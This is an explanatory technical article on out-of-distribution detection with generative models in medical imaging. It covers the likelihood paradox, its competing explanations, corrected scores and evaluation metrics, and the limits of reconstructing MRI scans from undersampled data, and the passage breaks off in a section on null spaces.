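# Out-of-distribution detection in medical generative models: flagging unfamiliar scans and the risks of overconfident reconstructions

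## Generative models, unfamiliar scans and how a score becomes a warning

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can then score new examples or produce them. In medical imaging, the training data are scans, and researchers use these models for two tasks. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies unfamiliar scans, meaning those that come from a different distribution than the training scans. Image reconstruction produces an image from raw scanner measurements, and a generative model helps when the scanner has taken fewer measurements than a full scan needs. In both tasks, the output depends on which patients were in the training set and is least trustworthy for patients unlike them.

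Roy, Dorent and Burgos (2026), in *Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior*, studied a case that illustrates both jobs. They trained a model on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) brain slices from 234 healthy people, so it saw no tumours during training. They then gave it slices from 1,251 patients with a brain tumour.

### Two roles for one model

When used as a detector, the model takes the finished scan and returns a score, either one number for the whole scan or a value for each pixel. In a common method, the model re-creates the scan as it might look in a healthy person. The scan and the re-creation should differ where there is a tumour, and the size of that difference, called the reconstruction error, is the score. This method assumes that a model of healthy brains cannot reproduce a tumour. According to *Conditional diffusion models for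 guided anomaly detection in brain images* (2025), this assumption often fails. In one control run, Roy and colleagues removed the component that lets the re-creation depart from the scan, and the model reproduced the tumours and detected nothing.

As an image maker, the model starts from incomplete measurements and supplies what they leave out. The usual framework is Bayes' rule. For a candidate image x and measurements y,

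log p(x | y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) + constant.

The first term on the right scores how well the candidate agrees with the measurements. The second is the prior, which encodes which images are plausible before any measurement of this patient. The prior determines the parts of the image that the measurements don't, and a prior learned from healthy brains favours healthy tissue there.

Lawry Aguila, Zemlyanker and colleagues (2025), in *Deep generative priors for 3D brain analysis*, used this tendency deliberately. They trained a prior on 7,383 scans of healthy brains. In scans of patients with tumours or old strokes, they then discarded the pixels inside a hand-drawn outline of the lesion and used the prior to fill the gap. This is useful because much of the software that measures brain anatomy fails on scans with large lesions. To check the result, they ran two anomaly detectors on the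 filled scans. On the stroke scans, one detector's anomaly map had almost no overlap with the original lesion area.

That is a success for a researcher who wants to measure the rest of the brain. In a diagnostic image, the same operation would be a hallucination, meaning realistic content that is false for this patient, including the false absence of a lesion. Lawry Aguila and colleagues chose which pixels to discard and knew what had been there, but when a scanner skips measurements, nobody has checked beforehand whether the skipped ones contained the evidence of a tumour.

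The detector of Roy and colleagues uses the same parts as a system that produces images. It treats the patient's scan as an imperfect measurement of an unseen healthy brain, and jointly estimates the healthy image x and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel. The method lets the scan deviate from x by a typical amount r/m, where r is the variation expected in normal tissue. The scan therefore has to match x at pixels where m is near 1, but may differ almost freely where m is near 0. The mask serves as the anomaly map. In effect, it shows where the estimate of x followed the prior instead of the scan, which a reconstructed image alone does not show.

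### Four families of generative model

Roy's model is a diffusion model. The other common families in this literature are variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and generative adversarial networks. These four families differ in how they represent the training scans and in whether they yield a likelihood, which is the probability density a model assigns to an image, usually given as a logarithm.

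A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses each scan into a small range of possible short codes, and a decoder network that turns a code back into an image. Training pushes the decoded image towards the original and keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution decodes into a plausible new scan. Computing a scan's exact likelihood would require summing over every code that could have produced it. A VAE gives only a bound on that likelihood, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) notes. VAEs became popular as detectors because compressing a scan into such a short code may lose a tumour if no training scan contained one.

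Normalizing flows compress nothing. A flow is a chain of reversible transformations that turns an image into noise of the same size, with a known bell-curve distribution. Because each step is reversible, the likelihood follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula,

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|,

where z is the noise that the image x maps to and the last term accounts for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around x. Running the chain backwards from random noise produces a new scan.

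A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Ideally, training stops when the discriminator can no longer distinguish them. The generator then represents the training distribution only implicitly, producing samples but no likelihoods. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, describe how such a generator serves as a prior. The software searches for the vector whose image, passed through a simulation of the scanner, best matches the real measurements. This search cannot find an image outside the generator's range, so some methods also adjust the generator to the patient.

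Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. Training adds random noise to real scans in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to predict the added noise at each level. A good prediction estimates the gradient of log p(x), the direction in which an image becomes more probable. To produce a scan, the model starts from pure noise and reverses the steps. In image reconstruction, the software also corrects the partial image after each step to bring it closer to the scanner's measurements. Diffusion models give a bound on the likelihood, but Abdi and colleagues point out that an equivalent deterministic version of the process gives the exact value.

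Researchers also combine the families. In *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023) compressed head scans of about 6.4 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) into 1,573 codes, using an encoder and decoder trained partly like a GAN. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then learned how probable each sequence of codes is. The likelihood therefore applies to the compressed scan, not the pixels. This matters because generative models often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, and there are mathematical reasons why high likelihood is a poor guide to familiarity.

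### MRI with missing measurements

An MRI scanner uses magnetic field gradients to shape the signal so that each sample measures one spatial frequency, meaning the strength and position of one pattern of stripes across the whole field of view. The grid of these samples is called k-space. Samples near its centre carry broad contrast, and samples further out carry edges and fine detail. An inverse Fourier transform converts a full grid into an image.

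Filling the grid takes time. Çukur and colleagues put a standard brain examination at 20 to 30 minutes, and estimate that advanced image reconstruction could shorten it to as little as 5 to 10. It does this by allowing undersampling, in which the scanner deliberately skips part of k-space. At an acceleration factor of R, the scanner collects 1/R of the samples, so at R = 4 it collects 64 lines of a 256-line grid. If the software sets the missing lines to zero, the image shows aliasing, in which shifted copies of the anatomy overlap. Many current clinical protocols run at R = 2 to 4 with parallel imaging, a classical technique that uses the different positions of several receiver coils to remove the aliasing.

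Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the measurement as y = Ax + n, where x is the image, A the action of the scanner and n noise. With enough lines missing, different images x produce the same y, and the set of image changes that leave the measurements unchanged is the null space of A. Image reconstruction has to choose among those images, typically by minimizing

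‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) is a penalty on implausible images (not the acceleration factor) and λ sets its weight. Older penalties express simple expectations, for instance that few coefficients suffice to describe the image. A generative model replaces them with a learned prior. Mai (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, observes that the information a learned prior fills in can hide a real finding or create a false one, and that a lesion of a few cubic millimetres barely moves a quality score averaged over millions of voxels.

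The same problem arises in computed tomography (CT). The scanner records X-ray projections at many angles, and a faster or lower-dose scan may use fewer of them.

Networks trained end to end, from undersampled data straight to a finished image, also learn a prior and sometimes perform better than generative models. Heckel and colleagues report that such networks were the top entries in two public MRI competitions, in 2020 and 2024. These networks learn from pairs of undersampled and full scans, whereas a generative prior learns from full scans alone and then works with different sampling patterns.

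### Unfamiliar, diseased and misread scans

How easily a detector can flag a scan depends heavily on how far the scan lies from the training data. Near-OOD scans are of the expected kind but show a disease absent from the training data, an artefact or the traits of a different scanner. Far-OOD scans show the wrong organ or come from the wrong imaging method. For a model trained on head CT, a head CT blurred by patient movement is near-OOD and a liver scan is far-OOD.

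Researchers draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD in different places. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of benchmarks for comparing detectors, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) started from one type of brain MRI in healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease. They counted brains with strokes or tumours as near-OOD and scans of the heart and abdomen as far-OOD. They also counted CT scans of the same people's brains as near-OOD, whereas Graham and colleagues class any wrong imaging method as far-OOD. They put scans from a withheld scanner model in a separate category, as a shifted version of familiar data. Abdi and colleagues define near-OOD as classes left out of training within one dataset, and far-OOD as any other dataset. Near-OOD results from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

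Every image file carries a label with the body part and scan type, but Graham and colleagues report from work with large clinical collections that these labels are sometimes wrong. Hospitals therefore can't rely on labels alone to catch far-OOD scans. Diagnostic software rarely rejects an input, and *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) warns that conventional systems may still return a probability of disease for an image unrelated to their task.

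An unfamiliar scan is one that differs from the training data, whether or not it shows disease. The tumours in Roy's study were unfamiliar only because the training scans were healthy. Graham and colleagues trained their model on 687 head CT scans that all showed a bleed in the brain, so a good familiarity score from that model doesn't indicate that the patient is healthy.

Whether a scan is unfamiliar also does not determine whether a model will fail on it. The same study tested this with three networks that outline bleeds and assign a confidence to each one. The researchers took 47 normal-quality scans, all with bleeds, and altered each in 15 ways. When they dimmed the images to a tenth or a hundredth of their brightness, all three networks tended to give false bleeds higher confidence than real ones, although the anatomy and disease had not changed. The networks marked comparatively few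 false bleeds on scans mirrored left to right, and the likelihood score barely distinguished these scans from normal ones. Models can fail on familiar scans too, as one of the networks did when it made many wrong predictions on the unaltered images. An OOD flag is best understood as indirect evidence that a model will make an error, and the strength of that evidence depends on the model.

### From a score to a flag

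A threshold turns a detector's continuous score into the decision a clinic needs. In the head CT study, normal scans had an average log-likelihood of about −5,800 and liver scans about −11,100. Graham and colleagues found that not running the bleed-marking network on scans below −7,000 would filter out most of the cases in which it produced many false bleeds. Abdi and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the scores of familiar scans held back from training, and flag a new scan if its score is improbable under that curve.

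Researchers often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar scan above a random familiar one, with scores arranged so that higher means more unfamiliar. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most unfamiliar scans at a given threshold. When Graham and colleagues deleted a block of slices from the upper part of the head, their likelihood score separated the damaged scans from normal ones with an AUROC of 96%. Yet the damaged scans averaged about −6,400, well above the threshold of −7,000 that works for the bleed-marking network, so that threshold would fail to flag most of them.

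The false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity is closer to practice. It is the share of familiar scans wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. Papers often call it FPR@95, but that abbreviation is ambiguous. Gutbrod and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of *familiar* scans pass, so their error rate is the share of unfamiliar scans that also pass. A flow-based detector in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) averaged an AUROC of 90.21% on near-OOD images and an FPR@95 of 29.08%. Under either definition, the detector misclassified more than a quarter of one group when it classified 95% of the other correctly, which is not apparent from the AUROC alone.

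The standard measure for detectors that mark a region is the Dice score, which rates the overlap between the marked region and the true lesion from 0 to 1. It equals twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. If a lesion covers 100 pixels and the detector marks 150, of which 80 are correct, the score is 160/250, or 0.64. On large tumours, Roy and colleagues reached an average of 0.72, against 0.56 for a VAE and between 0.37 and 0.63 for earlier diffusion methods. A method trained on artificial lesions scored higher than all of these, at 0.79. These are "best possible" scores because the threshold was chosen to give the highest overlap with the true outline, which a clinic would not have. Every test slice contained a tumour, so the scores don't measure how often a method would mark something in a healthy brain.

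### Rare scans and false alarms

When a detector runs on routine hospital scans, most of its flags are false alarms, because most of the scans are familiar. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are unfamiliar, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. It would flag 95 of the unfamiliar scans and miss five. It would also flag 990 of the 9,900 familiar scans, so only about 9% of its 1,085 flags would be correct. Staff would have to review, on average, more than eleven flagged scans for each unfamiliar one they found.

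The sensitivity and false-positive rate don't show how often a flag is correct, because each describes only one of the two groups. That also depends on the proportion of scans that are unfamiliar. If 1,000 of the 10,000 scans were unfamiliar, the same detector would be right in about half of its flags. To match that with only 100 unfamiliar scans, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1%.

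Research test sets can be at the opposite extreme. The altered head scans used by Graham and colleagues included 705 corrupted images and 47 normal ones, a reasonable design for testing which corruptions a score can detect. On that mixture, more than 99% of the hypothetical detector's flags would be correct.

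## Mathematical analysis of likelihood as a measure of familiarity

The simplest score for an unfamiliar scan is its likelihood under a model of familiar ones. Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994 that a system should reject any input with low density. In 2018, two groups found that density can be higher for images that look nothing like the training set than for the training images themselves. This was unexpected because training raises the density at the training images, and density must integrate to one over all possible images, so it should be low elsewhere. Researchers agree on the observation but not on its cause, and most of the corrected scores they have proposed assume a particular cause.

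### How each family of model yields a likelihood

A normalizing flow gives log p(x) exactly, as the log-density of the image's noise code plus a volume term.

A VAE gives the evidence lower bound,

log p(x) ≥ E_q(z|x)[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for image x, and p(z) is the standard normal distribution. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well from those codes. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q − log p], which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit use a tighter bound, the logarithm of the average of p(x|z)p(z)/q(z|x) over several codes drawn from the encoder.

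The deterministic version of a diffusion model works as a flow with infinitely many small steps. If the noising process has drift h(x,t) and noise strength g(t), the probability-flow equation is

dx/dt = h(x,t) − ½ g(t)² s(x,t),

where s is the network's estimate of the gradient of log p at noise level t. Solving it from the scan x₀ at t = 0 to near-pure noise x_T at t = T gives

log p(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·[h − ½ g² s] dt.

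The integral corresponds to a flow's volume term.

Several experiments also use autoregressive models such as PixelCNN, which predict each pixel from the pixels before it. The log-likelihood of an image is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each pixel value in this way. The transformer that Graham and colleagues used for head CT does the same with codes instead of pixels.

Papers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, −log p(x)/(d log 2) for an image of d numbers, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. In a continuous model, p(x) is a density, which must be integrated over a region to give a probability. A region of high density can therefore have almost no probability if its volume is small enough.

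### House numbers under a model of photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average log-likelihood was about 3,300 bits higher for house numbers than for the held-back photographs. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) independently found the same effect.

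A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs. The same effect appeared with PixelCNN and a VAE, and when handwritten digits (MNIST) were scored under a model trained on clothing pictures (FashionMNIST). A model trained on house numbers, however, gave photographs a lower likelihood. The CIFAR-10 model also never generated anything that looked like a house number. Likelihood was much worse than guessing at detecting house numbers as unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured an AUROC of 8.3% on this pair, where guessing would give 50%.

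Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. The volume term was clearly higher for house numbers, but a version of Glow with the same volume term for every image had the same problem. Averaging the likelihoods of five independently trained models left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

For the constant-volume version they could also approximate the gap. If familiar images p and unfamiliar images q have roughly the same mean x₀, then under the model p_θ

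E_q[log p_θ] − E_p[log p_θ] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p_θ(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p)},

where Σ_p and Σ_q are the covariances of the two collections. The curvature of this model's log-density is negative, so the collection with less variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have nearly the same mean as the photographs and less variance in all three colour channels (49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1, summed over pixels). In the researchers' phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. It follows that fading an image towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood, and it did so for both collections. Images of a single colour scored highest of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The approximation holds only near the mean, and the full version of Glow falls outside it.

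### Typical sets

In high dimensions, the most likely point of a distribution can be one that practically never occurs. Take 10,000 independent values from a standard bell curve, so that

log p(x) = −5,000 log 2π − ‖x‖²/2.

A standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions has a log-density of about −9,189 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at its centre. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is a sum of 10,000 squares that average 1, so nearly all samples lie between 97 and 103 from the centre. At a distance of 100, the log-density is about −14,189 nats, which is 5,000 lower than at the centre. Samples still almost never fall near the centre, because the volume of a thin shell grows with the 9,999th power of its radius, leaving almost no volume there. If the values were pixels, the centre would be a uniformly grey image and the samples would look like static.

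The typical set consists of the points whose −log p(x) is within a small margin ε of the entropy, H(p) = −E_p[log p]. In the example, it is a shell of radius 100. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that familiar images lie in the model's typical set, and that images of house numbers fall outside it because their density is too high.

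If the flow model Glow turned photographs into standard bell-curve noise, their noise codes would lie about 55.4 from the centre, the square root of 3,072. Choi and colleagues found average distances between 42 and 54 for photographs, house numbers and celebrity faces, so even the familiar images fell short of the expected distance. Scoring images by their deviation from that distance separated house numbers from photographs with an AUROC of 74.4%, but the AUROC for faces was only 22.9%. The geometry of the bell curve is sound, but a trained flow doesn't reproduce it closely enough for this test to work.

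### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explained the paradox with one line of algebra. Adding and subtracting log q inside the average gives

E_q[log p] = E_q[log q] − E_q[log q − log p] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p).

If the model assigns density p and unfamiliar images follow a distribution q, the average log-likelihood of those images is −H(q) − KL(q‖p). The KL term lowers this score as q departs from p, which is useful for detection. The entropy term depends only on how varied the unfamiliar images are among themselves. If the model is perfect, the KL term is zero for familiar images, and their average score is −H(p). Unfamiliar images therefore score higher on average whenever H(q) + KL(q‖p) is smaller than H(p).

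A one-dimensional example shows that unfamiliar data can have a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data, even when the model is perfect and the KL divergence is substantial. Let familiar data follow N(0, 1) and unfamiliar data follow N(0, 0.1²), and let the model be exactly N(0, 1). The average log-likelihood is −½ log 2π − ½ = −1.42 for familiar data and −½ log 2π − 0.005 = −0.92 for unfamiliar data. In terms of the decomposition, H(q) is −0.884 (the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative) and the KL divergence is 1.808, so the average for unfamiliar data is 0.884 − 1.808 = −0.924.

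With 10,000 such dimensions, unfamiliar samples score about 4,950 nats higher than familiar ones on average, while the familiar scores have a standard deviation of only 71 nats. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem used Chebyshev's inequality to show that if the average gap is μ and the variances of the two scores sum to σ², an unfamiliar sample scores higher than a familiar one with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². In this example, that bound is more than 99.9%.

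This account explains why the paradox occurs when unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images, but not the other way round, and experiments support it. Serrà and colleagues averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose at each step. They also compressed images from a dozen collections with formats such as PNG. Compressed size correlated so strongly and negatively with likelihood (below −0.9 for models of CIFAR-10) that the two would have performed about equally as detectors. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity has a similarly strong effect on the likelihood bounds of diffusion models.

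Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly. When they added faint random noise to the house numbers, the AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 100%. A real detector can't add noise only to unfamiliar images, so they used a separate pretrained network to measure how similar each image was to the training set, and added more noise to the less similar ones. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that variant the flow can respond only to the amount of noise, so the detection comes from the other network.

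These results show that likelihood follows complexity closely, but they don't give the entropy of either collection, which is very hard to estimate in high dimensions. The decomposition also implies that if a house number could never occur among the photographs, a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers an average log-likelihood of minus infinity, because the KL divergence would be infinite. But real models return moderate values, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

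### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that these failures occur mainly because the model fits the data distribution poorly. They would not expect the true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs to produce an image of a house number, even in infinitely many samples. They therefore take the true density of such an image to be zero, and any positive density the model assigns to it to be an error.

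The mistake can be almost invisible during training. Suppose there are 1,000,000 possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that never occur. A model wrongly moves 1% of the probability onto the unfamiliar images. Each of them now has a probability of 0.01/10,000 = 10⁻⁶, while the probability of each familiar image has fallen to 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model now rates every unfamiliar image as more likely than every familiar one, but the average log-likelihood of familiar data has dropped only from −13.8155 to −13.8256, and only about one in a hundred generated images is unfamiliar. If there were just 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough. Simple images plausibly form such a small set, since there are far fewer ways to make a smooth picture than a textured one.

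Zhang and colleagues also trained an autoregressive model with a penalty on the likelihood of unfamiliar images, and its likelihood on familiar images stayed high. The usual type of model can therefore provide a good solution, although ordinary training doesn't produce one. The penalty needs examples of the unfamiliar images beforehand, which limits its use in a hospital.

They raise two objections to the typical-set account, which assumes that house numbers can occur, however rarely, under the true distribution of the photographs. If so, no detector could separate the two collections perfectly, and a wrong model might do better than the right one. They produced an example of the second problem by treating one trained Glow model as the truth and briefly training another on its output. The true model detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 96%, and the briefly trained copy reached 98%.

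Their other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In long sequences of ones and zeros where each digit has a 75% probability of being a one, typical sequences contain about 75% ones. The all-ones sequence is the most probable single sequence, but it is not typical. Replacing one typical sequence with it gives a set of the same size with slightly more total probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability can't be the reason for calling the all-ones sequence unfamiliar. The argument is correct, but it does not make typicality tests useless. Zhang and colleagues think such tests can work because wrongly inflated scores lie far from the average training score.

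They concede that the assumption that house numbers and photographs never overlap cannot be tested, but their most general result does not need it. They proved that no score can beat guessing against every possible kind of unfamiliar data, even with perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution. A score reduces an image to one number, and one can build a different distribution whose scores are spread in exactly the same way. For example, if every point in a two-dimensional bell curve is moved onto the diagonal while keeping its distance from the centre, the data lie on a single line, but their log-densities under the original curve are distributed exactly as before.

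### High density with little probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a model can assign a high density to images of house numbers and still never generate one. This is possible if the region around those images has very little volume.

They illustrate it with a mixture of two three-dimensional Gaussians. The familiar component has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third. The unfamiliar component has width σ in one direction and ε in the other two, and it carries a small share δ of the probability. Its peak density is higher than the familiar component's whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, it is about ten times as high, yet only one draw in a thousand comes from the unfamiliar component.

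A component's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it is wide, here two for the familiar component and one for the unfamiliar. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so a model can assign high density to a thin region around them while giving that region almost no total probability. It couldn't do this for images more complex than the training set, because high density over their larger volume would add up to a substantial probability, and the model would generate them.

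Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Kamkari and colleagues don't attribute the paradox to poor fit. They point out that a flow trained on clothing pictures gave its own generated pictures a markedly lower likelihood than handwritten digits, so the paradox persists even when the model's own output counts as the familiar data. This doesn't rule out poor fit, because in the example with a million familiar images, 99 of every 100 generated images would also be familiar ones with slightly lower scores than the unfamiliar images. The two accounts also overlap, since both describe a small region where the model's density is wrongly high. Geometry alone doesn't explain why that region should contain house numbers in particular, so Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that flows respond mainly to local detail and to correlations between neighbouring pixels, which very different images can share.

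### Corrected scores

**Typicality test.** For a batch of M images, Nalisnick and colleagues compute

T = | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − Ĥ |,

where Ĥ is the average of −log p over the training set. They flag the batch if T exceeds a threshold, which they set by computing T for many random batches of held-back familiar images. The test assumes that unfamiliar images have an unusual average likelihood, in either direction. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and false alarms at about 1%, it flagged all batches of ten house numbers but only 42% of batches of two. It could not work for a model of celebrity faces tested on CIFAR-10, because the two sets of likelihoods peaked at almost the same value. The need for batches is awkward in medicine, where the question usually concerns one patient. The slices of one scan don't solve this, since they are not independent samples.

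**Likelihood ratio.** Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, were working on bacterial DNA. The likelihood in their model depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, and it separated unknown bacteria from known ones with an AUROC of only 62.6%. They therefore trained a second, "background" model p₀ on sequences with randomly altered letters, and used

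LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where a low value suggests unfamiliar data. The alterations should destroy meaningful patterns and leave general statistics intact. Averaged over unfamiliar data, the ratio equals KL(q‖p₀) − KL(q‖p), so the entropy cancels. The method assumes that background and meaningful content are independent and that both models capture the background equally well. Someone also has to choose how many letters or pixels to alter, with the help of real or simulated unfamiliar data. On VAEs, Xiao and colleagues found that the ratio reached an AUROC of only 26.5% for house numbers against photographs. They suggest that a VAE's short code smooths out the background, which weakens the contrast between the two models.

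**Complexity correction.** Serrà and colleagues use a general image compressor as the second model. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits per dimension,

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x),

and a high value suggests an unfamiliar image. The assumption is that a model beats a general compressor on the images it knows and loses to it on others. This raised Glow's AUROC for house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. It did little for images that resemble the training set. On CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other objects, PixelCNN++ (a later version of PixelCNN) went from 52.6% to 53.5%. With VAEs the correction can overshoot. Random noise and photographs differ by 1.86 bits per dimension under a VAE, against 5.33 under Glow, and the difference in compressed size outweighs the smaller gap. Xiao and colleagues measured an AUROC of 3.2% for noise, which the uncorrected likelihood had detected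 perfectly.

**WAIC.** The Watanabe–Akaike information criterion uses several independently trained models. Choi and colleagues trained five and computed

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)],

where the mean and variance run over the models and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. It assumes that the models disagree more about unfamiliar images. Choi and colleagues showed with simple bell curves that WAIC can't detect whether a point is typical, because like the likelihood it is highest at the centre. It nevertheless raised the AUROC for house numbers from 7.5% to 100%, which they described as a puzzle. Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this performance. For photographs flipped left to right the AUROC was 50.0%, the same blind spot as in the mirrored head CT scans of Graham and colleagues.

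**Likelihood regret.** Xiao and colleagues designed this score for VAEs. They keep the trained decoder fixed and adjust the code distribution τ to suit the one image under test. The regret is the resulting gain in the evidence lower bound ℒ,

LR(x) = max_τ ℒ(x; τ) − ℒ(x; τ₀),

where τ₀ is the encoder's original proposal. A large gain suggests that the encoder has not seen such images. On house numbers, the AUROC rose from 19.3% to 87.5%, but it was only 71.4% for celebrity faces and 69.1% for photographs of scenes. The method depends on the short code to limit how well the VAE can adapt to a single image. When the researchers let the decoder adapt as well, the AUROC for house numbers fell back to about 20%. An overfitted VAE also has larger regrets on new familiar images, which weakens the score.

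Kamkari and colleagues' dual threshold method flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its local intrinsic dimension is low. For a normalizing flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which a small change to the noise code noticeably changes the image. The method assumes that wrongly high densities occur only around simple images.

They tested several of these scores on the same trained flows, with the following AUROCs.

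| Score | Photographs → house numbers | Photographs → faces | House numbers → photographs | House numbers → faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 6.3% | 39.1% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 29.9% | 39.6% | 30.2% | 9.9% |
| Complexity correction | 83.5% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 63.9% |
| Dual threshold | 93.6% | 65.5% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

The collection before each arrow is the training set. In the two right-hand columns, plain likelihood worked, and both the ratio and the complexity correction made detection worse. Most papers had left out such easy cases. The dual-threshold figures somewhat overstate performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-positive rate, and finding that pair requires unfamiliar examples.

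*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the first five of these repairs reduce an image or batch to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. The impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues therefore applies to the single-image forms of these repairs, so each must fail to detect some kind of unfamiliar image. Some newer methods use more than the likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), for instance, tests whether the noise codes depart from the expected bell curve.

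### What these proofs leave open for medical scans

The derivations above assume known distributions, but nobody knows the true distribution of brain scans, healthy or diseased. The entropy formula can't predict whether tumours will raise or lower the likelihood without estimates of both entropies and the divergence. A tumour with an uneven texture might lower it, while a smooth cyst in place of patterned tissue might raise it. The impossibility theorem shows that every score fails on some distribution, but not that any real disease or scanner fault resembles that distribution.

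Overlap between the two distributions is also more plausible in medicine than it is for pictures of house numbers and animals. A brain with very early disease may produce a scan that a healthy brain could also have produced. If so, no score can separate the two groups perfectly.

Most of the paradox concerns whole collections of simple images, whereas a near-OOD scan may differ from a familiar one only in a small area. In the 10,000-dimensional bell curve, a lesion that doubles the variance of 100 values lowers the log-density by 50 nats on average. This is less than the standard deviation of 71 nats among familiar samples, and the AUROC is about 69% even though the model is perfect. If the lesion instead replaced those 100 values with a uniform patch at the mean, the log-density would rise by 50 nats on average. Real voxels are not independent, so these figures illustrate the problem but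 do not predict performance on scans.

Density also depends on how the image is represented. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh showed in 2020 that a reversible re-encoding of the data can change which images have the higher density, even under a perfect model. Choices such as how to rescale a scan's brightness, or whether to compress it into codes first, therefore affect the score.

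## Mathematical limits on reconstructing a scan from incomplete data

A likelihood score judges a scan that already exists. When a scanner skips measurements, software has to produce the scan first. Mathematical analysis can show how much the measurements leave open and which errors any method risks there. It starts from a more general form of the measurement model,

y = f(x) + e,

where the scanner's action f may be non-linear and e is noise. In MRI, f(x) is simply Ax, as before.

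### The null space

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of an image's two pixels. If the reading is 10, the image could be (5, 5), (9, 1) or any other pair with that sum. The scanner's null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), because adding an amount to one pixel and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged. If (5, 5) is healthy tissue and (9, 1) contains a lesion, comparing each image's sum with the reading cannot distinguish them, so the choice between them depends entirely on the prior.

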